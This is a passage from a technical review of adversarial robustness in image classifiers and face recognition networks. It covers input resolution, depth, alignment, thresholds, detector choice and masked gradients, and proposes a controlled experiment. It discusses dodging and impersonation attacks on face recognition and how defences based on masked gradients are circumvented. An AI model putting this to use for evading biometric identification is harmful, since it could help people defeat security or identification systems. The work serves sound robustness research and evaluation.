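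The network's input dimension and the number of values an attacker can change independently are different quantities. Most resolution experiments change both at once, because the attack perturbs exactly the values that the network receives.

A simple case shows why freedom matters. Suppose the software enlarges a 32-pixel image to 384 pixels by turning each pixel into a block of 12 by 12 copies. An attacker who alters the enlarged image can choose a separate sign for each of the 144 values in a block, and so moves the output by

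ε × (|g<sub>1</sub>| + |g<sub>2</sub>| + … + |g<sub>144</sub>|).

An attacker who alters the small image has to give all 144 copies the same change, and moves it by only

ε × |g<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub> + … + g<sub>144</sub>|.

If the gradient values in the block have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the second attacker achieves about one twelfth as much as the first. If the values all have the same sign, the two attackers do equally well. The second attacker can never do better, because the first can make any change that the second can.

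Fort (2022) ran a similar experiment in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*. A large vision transformer with an input of 384 by 384 pixels was given 32-pixel photographs enlarged to fit. Its task was to detect whether a photograph came from a different dataset than the one used in training, rather than to classify it. Changing the values in the enlarged photographs by at most one step out of 255 cut the area under the curve from 0.98 to 0.41, which is worse than guessing. The network was harder to fool when the photographs were perturbed before enlargement. Both tests used the same network and photographs, so the difference came from the number of values the attacker could change, which was 3,072 before enlargement and 442,368 after.

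*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* measures the effect of freedom more systematically. It keeps a ResNet50 at its usual 224 by 224 pixels and allows the attack to change only k randomly chosen values out of d. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the success rate depended almost entirely on a single quantity:

- ε × k/d under an l-infinity budget
- ε × √(k/d) under an l2 budget

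An attacker who controls a tenth of the input values needs ten times the change per value under an l-infinity budget, or about 3.2 times the length under an l2 budget, as one who controls them all. At the budgets tested, success dropped sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values. The same scaling held for smaller networks for digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The l2 scaling agrees with Fawzi and colleagues' result for random directions, and the l-infinity scaling agrees with the first-order estimate for an attacker who can change only part of a face crop.

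The paper suggests that restricting an attacker to k directions is effectively the same as giving the network only k inputs. The experiments do not test this, because they never change the input dimension d, and the square-root law implies that the two differ. If an attacker can change only half of a network's input values, each of those values must change twice as much to fool the network. If the network instead has half as many inputs, each must change only about 41% more, because each input has a larger weight.

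These results allow a rough check on the CLIP case, though neither paper makes this calculation. If the attack came before the resizing, an attacker on a 64-pixel image controlled only 8% as many values as the encoder received. Letting the attacker change every value the encoder received could lower the mean squared change by a factor of up to (224/64)², or about 12.

Above 224 pixels, the outcome depends on the resizing method. If each output pixel averages all the input pixels it covers, extra resolution gives the attacker no further advantage. If it depends only on the four nearest input pixels, the attacker can leave many of the others unchanged, and the mean squared change can keep falling in inverse proportion to the number of pixels, for a total fall that could approach a factor of 39. The measured factors of 6.5, 10 and 26 are all possible under this account, so the attacker's freedom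 plausibly caused the fall, though the separately trained classifiers could also have contributed.

### When larger images are more robust

Some experiments found exceptions, mostly with very small images or with defences. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) resized handwritten digits, house-number photographs and CIFAR-10 images, and trained ordinary networks of similar design at each size. Under three of their four attacks, robustness first rose with image size and then fell. Under the fourth, the C&W attack, networks trained on the smallest images were no less robust.

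Sun and colleagues suspect that networks for tiny images overfit, because these networks were also less accurate on clean images. The researchers counted only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, but a less accurate network may have narrow margins on those images too. The initial rise is therefore probably due to the loss of useful detail in tiny images rather than an advantage of higher dimension.

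Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, did not see this rise. They tested networks on images of digits and clothing at 14, 28 and 56 pixels per side. Undefended networks resisted attack best at 14 pixels, with one exception. On ImageNet photographs, undefended networks showed no clear trend.

The order often reversed when Pan and Zufelt compressed or smoothed the images before classification. Small images contain little detail, and with budgets of up to 8/255, smoothing the 14-pixel digits did more damage than the attack. Larger images kept enough detail to benefit from the processing. At 16/255, the 56-pixel images were again much easier to fool in several tests. A ranking by resolution can therefore depend on both the budget and how the images are processed before classification.

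Adversarially trained networks are the most important exception. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained networks at 224 pixels against changes of up to 4/255 per value, then tested them at other sizes without retraining. The networks were most robust at 256 to 288 pixels. They call this surprising because the same budget per value makes the attack stronger on a larger image. Under the square-root law, going from 224 to 288 pixels should reduce the change per value that a network withstands by 22%. The gain was marginal when they tested l2 perturbations and kept the change per pixel constant.

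A larger test image also makes objects cover more pixels. Training on random crops tends to enlarge objects too, so slightly larger test images may better match the object sizes the network was trained on. The result therefore shows that other effects can outweigh the loss of robustness from extra input values over a modest range of sizes, but not that training a network at a higher resolution would make it more robust.

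### Faces and irises

None of these experiments used a biometric recognition network. A limited search, mainly for face networks, found no study that varied the input resolution of a face or iris recognition network and measured its adversarial robustness. The closest is *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), which attacks classifiers of celebrity photographs at 32, 64 and 128 pixels per side. It assesses the attacks with a detector for perturbed images and does not test whether a system recognises the person, so it cannot show how the smallest perturbation that fools a face recognition network changes with resolution.

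The general results give only a rough idea of what to expect. Under the square-root law, doubling the side of a face crop from 112 to 224 pixels should halve the change per value that the network withstands. If the best food and AI-generated-image networks of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues lost robustness at a steady rate between 64 and 400 pixels, the same doubling would reduce that change by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. For Yang and colleagues' ArcFace network, these reductions would lower the median change needed for dodging from 1.53 steps to about 0.8 to 1.1.

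Face networks could do better or worse than this. ResNet50 averages its final features over all positions, which may have helped limit the loss of robustness in the food experiment. ArcFace passes its final features to a fully connected layer instead, so it would lack this possible benefit. Iris recognition relies on fine texture, so it might be more like identifying an image generator, the task with the largest losses. But extra detail could also widen the gap between genuine pairs and the threshold.

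The number of values an attacker can change also depends on where the attack enters the system. Suppose a face covers 40 by 40 pixels in a camera image, and the software enlarges it to the usual 112 by 112. Someone who alters the camera image controls the face's 4,800 colour values, about 13% of the 37,632 that the network receives. Someone who alters the aligned crop controls all 37,632. Enlarging the same face to 224 by 224 pixels would quadruple the number of values the second attacker controls but leave the first attacker's number unchanged.

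## How budgets, image alignment and thresholds distort comparisons

Several testing choices can change which of two networks looks more robust, including where the attack enters the system, the unit used to measure the perturbation, how the photograph is prepared, the threshold and the strength of the attack. If these differ between tests, readers may mistake an effect of the measurement for an effect of depth, input dimension or training.

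### Three measures of one perturbation

Suppose an attack on a network for 112 by 112 colour crops has to change every value by 1.5 steps out of 255, while an attack on a network for 224 by 224 crops needs only 1 step. In this invented example, the ranking depends on the measure:

| Measure | 112 × 112 | 224 × 224 | More robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change per value | 1.5 steps | 1.0 step | 112 × 112 |
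| Mean squared change | 0.000035 | 0.000015 | 112 × 112 |
| Total l2 length | 1.14 | 1.52 | 224 × 224 |

The larger crop has the greater total length because its changes, though smaller, add up over four times as many values. The same reversal occurred in the food experiment of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, where the total length rose with resolution while the change per value fell. Anyone comparing only total lengths would have concluded that large inputs make a network more robust, and would have attributed its fragility to depth or training instead.

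A per-value measure can mislead in the other direction. If two networks fail at the same total perturbation length, dividing by √d makes the one with the larger input look more fragile. This is reasonable if the attacker can alter every value the network receives. But if the attacker alters a camera image of fixed size, dividing by √d would falsely favour the input-dimension explanation.

The largest change and the mean squared change can also lead to different rankings. Suppose the attack on the larger crop changes a quarter of the values by 2 steps and leaves the rest unchanged. The mean squared change and total length stay the same as in the table, but the largest change is now 2 steps, so the larger crop also appears more robust by this measure.

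Papers sometimes use the same name for different quantities. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, reports l2 budgets as a root mean square. Its budget of 0.005 means that each value typically changes by about 1.3 steps on the 0–255 scale. Mistaking this budget for the total l2 length on a 299 by 299 colour image would underestimate the perturbation about 500-fold.

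### Photographs that deployed systems never process

Some dodging methods are meant for privacy. They let people alter their own photographs before posting them, so that face recognition systems no longer match the photographs to them. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined how researchers had tested 13 such methods published between 2021 and 2026, reading the released code where possible.

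Deployed systems normally detect the face, align it and crop it. Only one of the 13 methods, TIP-IM, was tested with all three steps. Seven were tested on whole photographs resized to the network's input size, although one of these used photographs from an already aligned dataset. Four were tested on faces cropped to a detector's box, and the procedure for the remaining one is undocumented.

Parlayıcı and colleagues then scored the same altered files twice, once as whole photographs and once as aligned crops. They computed each perturbation on three face networks and tested it on a fourth, using a separate threshold for whole photographs and for aligned crops. The standard attack in the table is an iterative gradient attack with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. The face-focused attack, their earlier method, concentrates its changes on the face.

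| Perturbation | Dodging success, whole photograph | Dodging success, aligned crop | Effect of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 54.8% | 24.4% | Loses 56% of its success |
| Face-focused attack | 92.9% | 86.0% | Loses 7% of its success |
| TIP-IM | 17.8% | 42.9% | More than doubles |

Testing on whole photographs instead of aligned crops changes the methods' ranking as well as their scores. In a matched run on 300 photographs, TIP-IM came last of four methods by 42.4 percentage points on whole photographs, but scored within the range of the other three on aligned crops.

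How much success an attack loses depends on the networks. On three newer networks that Parlayıcı and colleagues had not used to compute the perturbations, the standard attack lost 90% to 98% of its success and the face-focused attack lost 20% to 69%. On the original four networks, the standard attack lost 36% of its success instead of 56% when they recomputed the perturbations with each network's recommended preprocessing.

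A small test on the commercial service Face++ supports the scores measured on aligned images. With 99 photographs altered by the standard attack, dodging succeeded in 13.1% of cases on Face++, compared with laboratory rates of 13.0% on aligned crops and 72.0% on whole photographs.

### How a half-pixel shift can undo an attack

Cropping, which removes any perturbation outside the face, explains little of the loss. Parlayıcı and colleagues added the steps of the deployed procedure one at a time. The standard attack lost 4.7 percentage points from cropping, 1.5 from rotation and 26.6 from the change in resampling.

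Both procedures resample the photograph, which means they compute a new grid of pixels from the existing one. The whole-photograph test shrinks the image from 256 pixels per side to 112. The aligned procedure fits a region about 199 pixels wide into the same 112, so the face comes out 1.28 times larger and the software samples the photograph at different positions.

A simple example shows why the positions matter. Suppose an attack changes the pixels in a row alternately by +8 and −8 steps. Software that keeps every second pixel retains only the +8 changes, but after a shift of one pixel it retains only the −8 changes. A smooth perturbation would hardly differ between neighbouring pixels, so the same shift would have little effect on it.

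Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the effect of image alignment by moving the sampling positions half an output pixel, about 1.14 pixels in the original photograph, without changing the scale or the crop. On IR152, a residual face network with 152 layers, the standard attack's success fell from 66.0% to 10.5%. The face-focused attack lost at most 3.5 percentage points on any network. When they restricted the standard attack to smooth perturbations, its average loss from the half-pixel shift fell from 30.0 points to 1.2.

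The face-focused attack was sensitive to scale. On IR152, its success rate fell from 95.3% at the scale used to compute the perturbation to 71.0% when the face was 1.28 times larger.

The effect of sampling positions can be mistaken for an effect of input dimension. FaceNet takes images of 160 by 160 pixels, whereas the other three networks take 112 by 112. When whole photographs were replaced with aligned crops, the standard attack lost only 2.7 points on FaceNet, but 26.0 to 53.4 points on the others. FaceNet's smaller loss may come at least partly from its sampling positions rather than its larger input, because in a separate run, using the other networks' sampling positions for FaceNet raised the loss from 9.5 to 28.5 points.

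In whole-photograph tests, a perturbation computed on networks with 112-pixel inputs works better against another network that samples the photograph at the same positions. A network with a different input size therefore looks harder to fool. This could hide a real loss of robustness from large inputs, or lead researchers to attribute the network's apparent robustness to its architecture or training.

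### Thresholds borrowed from another procedure

Ten of the 13 methods used the same four thresholds, one for each network, which date from 2021 or earlier and were meant to give a false accept rate of 1%. Parlayıcı and colleagues checked them on all 124,750 pairs from 500 unaltered photographs. The false accept rates were 0.8% to 2.0% on aligned crops but 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs. Whole photographs of different people score as more similar than aligned crops do because they share features such as framing and background. The dataset had no identity labels, but a second check on 500 labelled people gave a similar result, with rates of 1.5% to 8.9% on whole photographs.

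If the similarity threshold is too low, dodging looks harder because the attack must push the similarity further down, and impersonation looks easier because less similarity is enough. AMT-GAN, which hides its perturbation in added makeup, achieved impersonation in 30.2% of attempts on whole photographs with the old thresholds and 14.1% with corrected ones. With the corrected thresholds, alignment made no clear difference to its success, so the threshold distorted this method's results more than resampling did.

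The threshold error also varied between networks. On whole photographs, the compact network MobileFace needed a threshold of 0.402 instead of 0.302, while the deeper IR152 needed 0.202 instead of 0.167. Using the old values would therefore overstate MobileFace's resistance to dodging more than IR152's, falsely making depth appear to weaken networks. In an impersonation test, the same error would falsely make depth appear protective.

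The per-network thresholds of Yang and colleagues avoid this error, but they do not hold every network to the same false accept rate.

### Why success rates saturate

A success rate cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so it hides differences near either end. Parlayıcı and colleagues showed this by running the standard attack at six budgets on 300 photographs:

| Budget (steps of 255) | Success on whole photographs | Points lost on aligned crops | Change in cosine similarity |
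|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | 2.7 | −0.030 |
| 12 | 25.2% | 11.0 | −0.037 |
| 16 | 59.6% | 22.2 | −0.037 |
| 21 | 84.5% | 20.1 | −0.034 |
| 26 | 93.2% | 10.7 | −0.032 |
| 32 | 96.3% | 5.2 | −0.028 |

The number of points lost varies by a factor of 8.2, which makes alignment appear to matter much more at medium budgets, but the threshold-free measure in the last column varies by a factor of only 1.34.

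To derive it, let c be the cosine similarity between the altered photograph and the original, and τ the threshold. The margin by which dodging succeeds is τ − c. Moving from whole photographs (w) to aligned crops (a) changes this margin by

(τ<sub>a</sub> − τ<sub>w</sub>) − (c<sub>a</sub> − c<sub>w</sub>).

For an unaltered photograph both similarities are 1, so only the difference in thresholds remains. Subtracting this baseline leaves the paired change in cosine similarity,

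Δcos = c<sub>w</sub> − c<sub>a</sub>.

A negative value means that the altered photograph stays closer to its original after alignment, so the whole-photograph test overstated the attack's effect. The formula contains no threshold, so calibration errors cannot affect it.

The measure does not give an error rate and is not directly comparable between networks. The similarity scores of different people have a standard deviation of about 0.16 on FaceNet but 0.06 on a newer 50-layer ArcFace network, so a change of 0.1 is about 0.6 standard deviations on FaceNet and 1.7 on ArcFace. Averages across networks can also mislead, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel. For the face-focused attack, the average change was −0.013 across four networks but −0.063 without MobileFace, where the change had the opposite sign.

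A fixed budget can make it look as if only training matters. The ordinary face networks that Yang and colleagues tested had median dodging perturbations below 2 steps, so a budget of 8 steps would probably defeat nearly all of them and hide any differences due to depth or input size. The adversarially trained networks would still look more robust.

### Different face detectors

The choice of face detector can also change an attack's success, even when the recognition network stays the same. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) compared seven detectors for cropping the face, using 3,000 photographs of 300 people. They used ArcFace both to compute and to test the perturbations. The attacker knew the network but not the preprocessing.

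Dodging succeeded at least 99% of the time when the attack and the system used the same detector, but as little as 22% of the time when they used different ones. In the cases that Croft and colleagues analysed, the overlap between two detectors' crops was by itself a poor predictor of the loss of attack strength, explaining only about 15% of the variation.

In one comparison, switching the system's detector from MTCNN to Dlib's greatly changed the attack's effect on similarity but barely changed its success rate. The perturbation was computed with MTCNN. When the system also used MTCNN, the average similarity fell to −0.58 and dodging success was 100%. With Dlib's detector, the similarity was +0.56 and success was 96%. With OpenCV's detector, the similarity was lower than with Dlib's, at +0.39, but success was only 66%.

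The thresholds probably explain this odd order, because Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each detector at a false accept rate of 5%. They do not report how often unaltered photographs failed to match, so some of the apparent successes with Dlib may be ordinary false rejections.

The perturbation can also move the detector's crop. When Croft and colleagues ran MTCNN again on altered photographs, the new face box overlapped the old one by 93% to 94%. This shift weakened two of the three attacks, raising the average similarity from −0.58 to −0.30 for one and from −0.16 to 0.00 for the other. In tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues, similar errors in the position of facial landmarks slightly helped the attacks. They attribute the difference to the image used to compute the perturbation, which was the detector's crop in Croft's 2025 study and the whole photograph in their own.

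Croft and colleagues did not study alignment, as their photographs were already aligned. Alignment seems to remove much of the effect of switching face detectors, since it places the same facial landmarks at the same positions whichever detector is used. In the main tests of Parlayıcı and colleagues, switching detectors before alignment changed success by at most 1.5 points. If images are not aligned, and a deep network and a shallow one are tested with different detectors, a difference in crops could look like an effect of depth.

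### Weak attacks and masked gradients

A weak attack makes networks look more robust than they are, and if it overstates some networks' robustness more than others', it can also change their ranking. The table gives the median change per value that Yang and colleagues needed for dodging under an l2 budget, on a 255-step scale. The C&W attack is the strongest of the three attacks.

| Face network | One-step attack | 20 iterations | C&W attack |
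|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace (public, 20 layers) | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 1.12 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| ArcFace (public, 50 layers) | 1.09 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| ResNet50 | 1.53 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

ResNet50 looks 40% more robust than ArcFace under the one-step attack, but the two are equal under the C&W attack. With the same change of attack, ResNet50's lead over the 20-layer CosFace network shrinks from 58% to 22%, and ShuffleNetV1 goes from ahead of CosFace to slightly behind it. In this comparison, a weak attack would exaggerate the benefit of a deeper or larger network.

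Masked gradients cause a more serious error. A network has masked gradients when an image it would misclassify lies nearby but the gradients do not lead an attack to it. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes in defences for image classifiers. A step such as rounding may have no useful derivative, random changes to the image may make each gradient unreliable, and a very long chain of computation may make gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks designed to get round the masking defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

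Random resizing and padding was one of the six defences. On ImageNet photographs, the redesigned attack reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of about 8/255, so the defence's strong result in Yang and colleagues' face benchmark may be partly an artefact.

JPEG compression nearly doubled the Softmax-IR face network's median dodging change under the one-step l2 attack, from 1.30 to 2.46 steps, but gave the network no benefit against the C&W attack.

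Interpolation can also interfere with gradients. Croft and colleagues found that the choice among four interpolation methods usually mattered little, with one exception. When they computed the momentum attack with nearest-neighbour interpolation, the altered photograph's similarity to the original stayed between 0.87 and 0.99, whereas it was below zero with the other methods. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies some pixels and skips the rest, so the gradient at every skipped pixel is zero and the attack does not change it. That may explain why the perturbation had little effect on systems that blend neighbouring pixels, but not why it also failed when the system used nearest-neighbour interpolation.

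Dodging tests can also mislead if they compare a photograph with itself, because the gradient at the first step is then zero in exact arithmetic. In practice, rounding errors usually give the attack a direction. But Parlayıcı and colleagues found a gradient of exactly zero for 1.3% of images on IR152 and counted those attacks as failures. If such failures were more common in deeper networks, depth would appear to increase robustness. If a defence or training method masked gradients, the results would instead wrongly support the view that training determines robustness.

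Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on its size fails to reach 100% success.
- Random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not increase success.

The DeepPrint fingerprint results show the first sign, so masked gradients are another possible explanation for them.

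A defence can mask gradients without showing any of the five signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example among defences that add random noise inside the network. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes several ways to measure it. Such a measure could show whether gradients become less useful to an attack as a network gets deeper, which a pass-or-fail test would miss.

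## Experiments that could separate depth from input dimension

Published comparisons cannot separate depth from input dimension because the networks also differ in other ways. The 15 face networks that Yang and colleagues compared differ in depth, number of weights, block design, training loss, threshold and input size. Their software also gives every network the same 112 by 112 crop and resizes it inside the model, so an attack on that crop controls 37,632 values whatever the network's own input size. Pan and Zufelt describe a wider problem with image classifiers, which engineers usually make deeper when the images get larger.

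Studies of general image classifiers have varied one factor at a time. Huang, Lu and colleagues varied depth from 16 to 70 layers, but only on images of one size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues varied image size with one network design. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested four designs at four image sizes, but they did not vary the depth of any design, and they started the convolutional networks from weights pretrained on ImageNet. They leave open whether the loss of robustness at high resolution comes from image geometry or network architecture.

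A limited search found no face or iris studies that varied depth and input resolution together and measured adversarial robustness. An experiment with 120 face networks could do this.

### 120 face networks

The experiment covers every combination of four depths, three input sizes and two training regimes, with five training runs from different random initial weights for each of the 24 combinations. All the networks share a residual architecture with one layer at the start, two in each block and one at the end. Networks with 6, 12, 24 and 48 blocks therefore have 14, 26, 50 and 98 layers.

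In every network, half of the blocks are in the third of four stages, and the rest are split equally among the other three. These proportions have to stay fixed because Huang, Lu and colleagues found that moving blocks between stages changes robustness. Block type also mattered in their adversarially trained networks, where two-layer blocks worked better at small sizes and three-layer blocks at large ones. Standard ResNets change from two-layer to three-layer blocks between 34 and 50 layers, so a comparison across that point mixes the effects of depth and block type. Huang, Lu and colleagues also found that squeeze-and-excitation modules, which rescale a network's channels, reduced robustness in their standard form. Yang and colleagues' public ArcFace network contains such modules, another difference from their 20-layer networks.

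The colour crops measure 56, 112 or 224 pixels per side, so the input dimension d is 9,408, 37,632 or 150,528. Every original photograph must show the face at 224 pixels per side or more, because enlarging a smaller face would add values without adding detail. Averaging blocks of 2 by 2 or 4 by 4 pixels in the largest crop gives the smaller ones.

All the networks train on the same photographs of the same people, with the same loss. Half receive ordinary training, and the rest receive adversarial training with a budget of 2/255 per value at every input size. The training attack always runs for its full number of steps, unlike the one used by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues.

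Each network has its own threshold, which is set to give a false accept rate of 0.1% on the same pairs of different people. With 100,000 such pairs, about 100 false accepts determine the threshold. A white-box attack then searches for the shortest perturbation that flips each decision, using only pairs that every network judges correctly before the attack. Each network's result is the median of γ, the mean squared change per value, calculated separately for dodging and impersonation.

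The attack alters the aligned crop directly, which avoids the loss of attack success that alignment can cause. This loss can be large. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included alignment in the calculation of the perturbation, the standard attack's success on aligned crops rose from 24.4% to 74.6%.

The attack's step size has to suit the image size. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* reports that some standard step sizes were too short for an attack to use its whole budget. For an l2 budget ε and T steps, the paper uses a step of 2ε/√T. If the change per input value is fixed, ε grows as √d, so 224-pixel crops need steps four times as long as 56-pixel crops do. Using the shorter steps for both sizes could make the networks with large inputs look more robust than they are.

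### Keeping the filters in proportion

A 3-by-3-pixel filter covers one sixteenth as much of the face in a 224-pixel crop as in a 56-pixel crop. The same is true of every later layer's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence one of its units. At high resolution, a shallow network might therefore never combine distant parts of the face before its last layer, whereas a deep one would. This difference would appear in the regression as an interaction between depth and input dimension.

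Changing only the first layer allows the input size to vary with little other change to the network. The layer's filters measure 3 by 3 pixels for the smallest crops, 6 by 6 for the middle size and 12 by 12 for the largest, and move in steps of one, two and four pixels respectively. Each filter therefore covers the same fraction of the face at every size, and the output is always a 56 by 56 grid, so the remaining layers can be identical. With 64 filters, the first layer has 1,728 weights at the smallest size and 27,648 at the largest, a negligible difference in a network with millions of weights.

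The larger filters could themselves affect robustness. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) trained ResNet-50 classifiers on five image datasets and found that larger first-layer filters improved accuracy under random noise. A few extra networks could test for this effect by using 3 by 3 filters whose weights are spaced two or four pixels apart. These filters cover the same area as the larger ones without adding weights, as in the experiment of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

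### Fitting the exponents

For each training regime, the researchers fit

log γ = a + b<sub>L</sub> log(L/36.5) + b<sub>d</sub> log(d/37,632) + b<sub>Ld</sub> log(L/36.5) × log(d/37,632),

with logarithms to base 2. The constants 36.5 and 37,632 are the geometric means of the four depths and the three input dimensions, so b<sub>L</sub> and b<sub>d</sub> describe a network in the middle of the range. If b<sub>d</sub> is −1, doubling d halves γ. Doubling the side of the image quadruples d, which cuts γ to a quarter and halves the typical change per value. The interaction b<sub>Ld</sub> is the amount by which the exponent on d changes when depth doubles.

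The regression treats each network as one observation. Testing thousands of pairs on a network makes its median more precise but doesn't show how much another network with the same design would differ. The gap in dodging results between Yang and colleagues' AM-IR and CosFace-IR networks, which share an architecture and a loss formula, can serve as a pessimistic estimate of that difference. If random starting weights caused the whole gap, 60 networks per regime would still give 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.12 for b<sub>L</sub>, ±0.08 for b<sub>d</sub> and ±0.07 for the interaction. With one network per combination, the interval for b<sub>L</sub> would widen to ±0.30.

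A straight line in log L would not fit one version of the depth view, in which every layer enlarges a disturbance by the same percentage relative to the signal. If that percentage were 1%, going from 14 to 26 layers would reduce the change a network withstands by 11%, and going from 50 to 98 layers would reduce it by 38%. The points would bend downwards, so the researchers should also fit a model with L in place of log L. The experiment uses four depths so that it can detect this bend. A smaller experiment with only the two extreme depths, the two extreme sizes and ordinary training would need 20 networks. It could estimate b<sub>L</sub> to within about 0.16, but could not detect a bend.

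### What each explanation predicts

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* offers a precedent for judging theories by the scaling exponents they predict. Its results for attacks confined to k dimensions follow the scaling that linear models predict, whereas it interprets the theory of Shafahi and colleagues as implying no dependence on k. The paper does not treat this mismatch as a refutation, because that theory rests on a chain of inequalities and is not meant to predict exact scaling.

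The table gives a simplified version of each view's predictions for the face experiment. The predictions assume that the gap between a pair's score and the threshold does not change with image size.

| Quantity | Depth | Input size, through gradients | Geometry of the data | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent on L | Negative | 0 | 0 | Differs between regimes |
| Exponent on d, detailed photographs | −1 | −1 | Between −1 and 0 | Differs between regimes |
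| Exponent on d, copied pixels | −1 | −1 | 0 | Differs between regimes |
| Exponent on d, untrained networks | −1 | −1 | No clear prediction | 0 |
| Interaction of L and d | 0 | 0 | 0 | No clear prediction |

The depth column contains −1 because γ is defined by dividing the squared l2 length of the minimum perturbation by d. If the layers' stretch factors do not depend on image size, that length is the same at every size, so γ scales as 1/d. An exponent of −1 on d is therefore not evidence against the depth view. The exponent on L is the test of that view.

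The geometric view is consistent with a range of exponents for detailed photographs. If images filled the cube of possible inputs evenly, the distance to the nearest error would stay roughly constant as d grew, which again gives an exponent of −1. If only the number of ways in which faces vary matters, the exponent depends on how much variation the extra detail adds, and could be close to 0.

### Adding pixels without adding detail

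To test size alone, the researchers enlarge the 56-pixel crops to 112 and 224 pixels by copying pixels, then train 40 more networks, with 14 or 98 layers, on the enlarged images. These images contain no new detail, and Shafahi and colleagues' proof implies that the best possible classifier would lose no robustness on them. If the trained networks do lose robustness, neither extra detail nor an unavoidable geometric limit can be the cause.

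Copying existing pixels is a better way to enlarge the images than inserting blank ones, because blank pixels affect ordinary accuracy. When Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted rows and columns of constant values into CIFAR-10 photographs in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 90.5% to 95.6%. Under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 0.07% without the added pixels and zero with them. Both figures are too close to zero to show which network was more fragile.

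Resetting the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack brought accuracy back up to 88.1%, so most of the damage had come from pixels that carried no information about the picture. But the attack did not account for the reset, and much of its perturbation budget went to changes that the reset erased. An attack on the original pixels alone might have caused far more errors than remained after the reset.

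A similar measurement is possible with copied pixels. Copying each pixel of a 56-pixel-wide crop into a 4×4 block gives a 224-pixel-wide crop in which the 16 values in each block are equal for every natural image. Any perturbation can be split into a change in each block's average and differences within the block. If the gradient's direction is unrelated to this split, 15/16 of the perturbation's squared length, or 94%, will be in the differences. A higher share would mean that training had left the network especially sensitive to patterns that no training image contained.

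### Limiting what the attacker can change

A larger input also gives the attacker more values to change. To hold that number at 9,408 for every input size, a second attack on the same networks must change all the pixels in each block together. The blocks measure 2 by 2 pixels in the middle crop and 4 by 4 in the largest.

The result depends on the signs of the gradient within a block. If they are random, the restriction weakens the attack just enough to cancel the √d growth, and the exponent on d is 0. The exponent stays at −1 if the signs are all the same, because the restriction then doesn't weaken the attack. An exponent near 0 would mean that the extra vulnerability of large inputs requires fine patterns, which a smaller image cannot contain.

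Downsampling inside the network checks the whole procedure. A few extra networks average each block of pixels before their first filter, which reduces every image to 56 by 56 pixels. An attacker can then do no more with 16 pixels in a block than with one, since only their average matters. The exponent on d must therefore be 0, apart from the effect of pixels that reach black or full brightness. Any other result would point to a fault in the attack or in how the software prepares the images.

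### Networks without training or without depth

Testing untrained networks shows whether the pattern exists before training. These networks have no useful threshold, so the researchers measure the change per input value that turns an embedding by a tenth of the median angle between embeddings of different people. A fixed angle would be misleading because a very deep untrained network can give nearly the same embedding to every image.

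Either result is possible in this test, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorems do not cover residual networks, and De Palma and colleagues' guarantee weakens the more a network shrinks the image. With a final feature map of 7 by 7, the network shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 for the smallest crops and 32 for the largest.

If the exponent on d is −1 before and after ordinary training, training did not create the effect. If it is −1 only after training, a likely cause is the mechanism Haldar and colleagues proposed, in which training leaves weights in directions where the images barely vary.

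The experiments should also test matchers without depth on the same crops. The design of these matchers must be known, which was not the case for the commercial matcher that Goswami and colleagues tested. Training a single linear layer with the same loss would show whether the exponent on the input dimension d appears at depth L = 1.

A matcher with fixed Gabor filters can test the effect of the images alone. If the images are enlarged by copying pixels and the filters are enlarged to match, the weighted sum behind each bit grows by the same factor as the largest shift an attacker can cause in it. The change per pixel value needed to flip a bit therefore stays constant. If this matcher's robustness still fell as 1/d, the cause would be the measurement and not the gradients of deep networks.

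### The gradient as an intermediate step

The gradient view specifies a route from input size to fragility, and each part of it is measurable. The first-order formula for γ applies to embeddings too, with M as the angle by which a pair's embeddings must move to reach the threshold and g as the gradient of that angle. If G = √d × ‖g‖<sub>2</sub> is the rate at which the best perturbation turns the embedding per unit of typical change per value, the formula becomes

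γ = M² / G².

If the gradient view is right, G grows as √d and does not depend on L. Adding log M and log G to the regression should then reduce the coefficients of L and d to about 0. If the coefficient of L stayed negative, depth would be affecting robustness through something the gradient at the original image does not capture, such as the curvature of the decision boundary.

Such a correlation could still mislead, because training shapes both the gradient and the minimum perturbation, so an intervention would be stronger evidence. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that training on equal parts clean and perturbed images is equivalent, to first order, to adding ε/2 times the size of the gradient to the loss. Researchers could penalise G directly and adjust the penalty until G is equal at all three image sizes. If robustness then no longer depended on image size, the gradient would explain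 why it did before.

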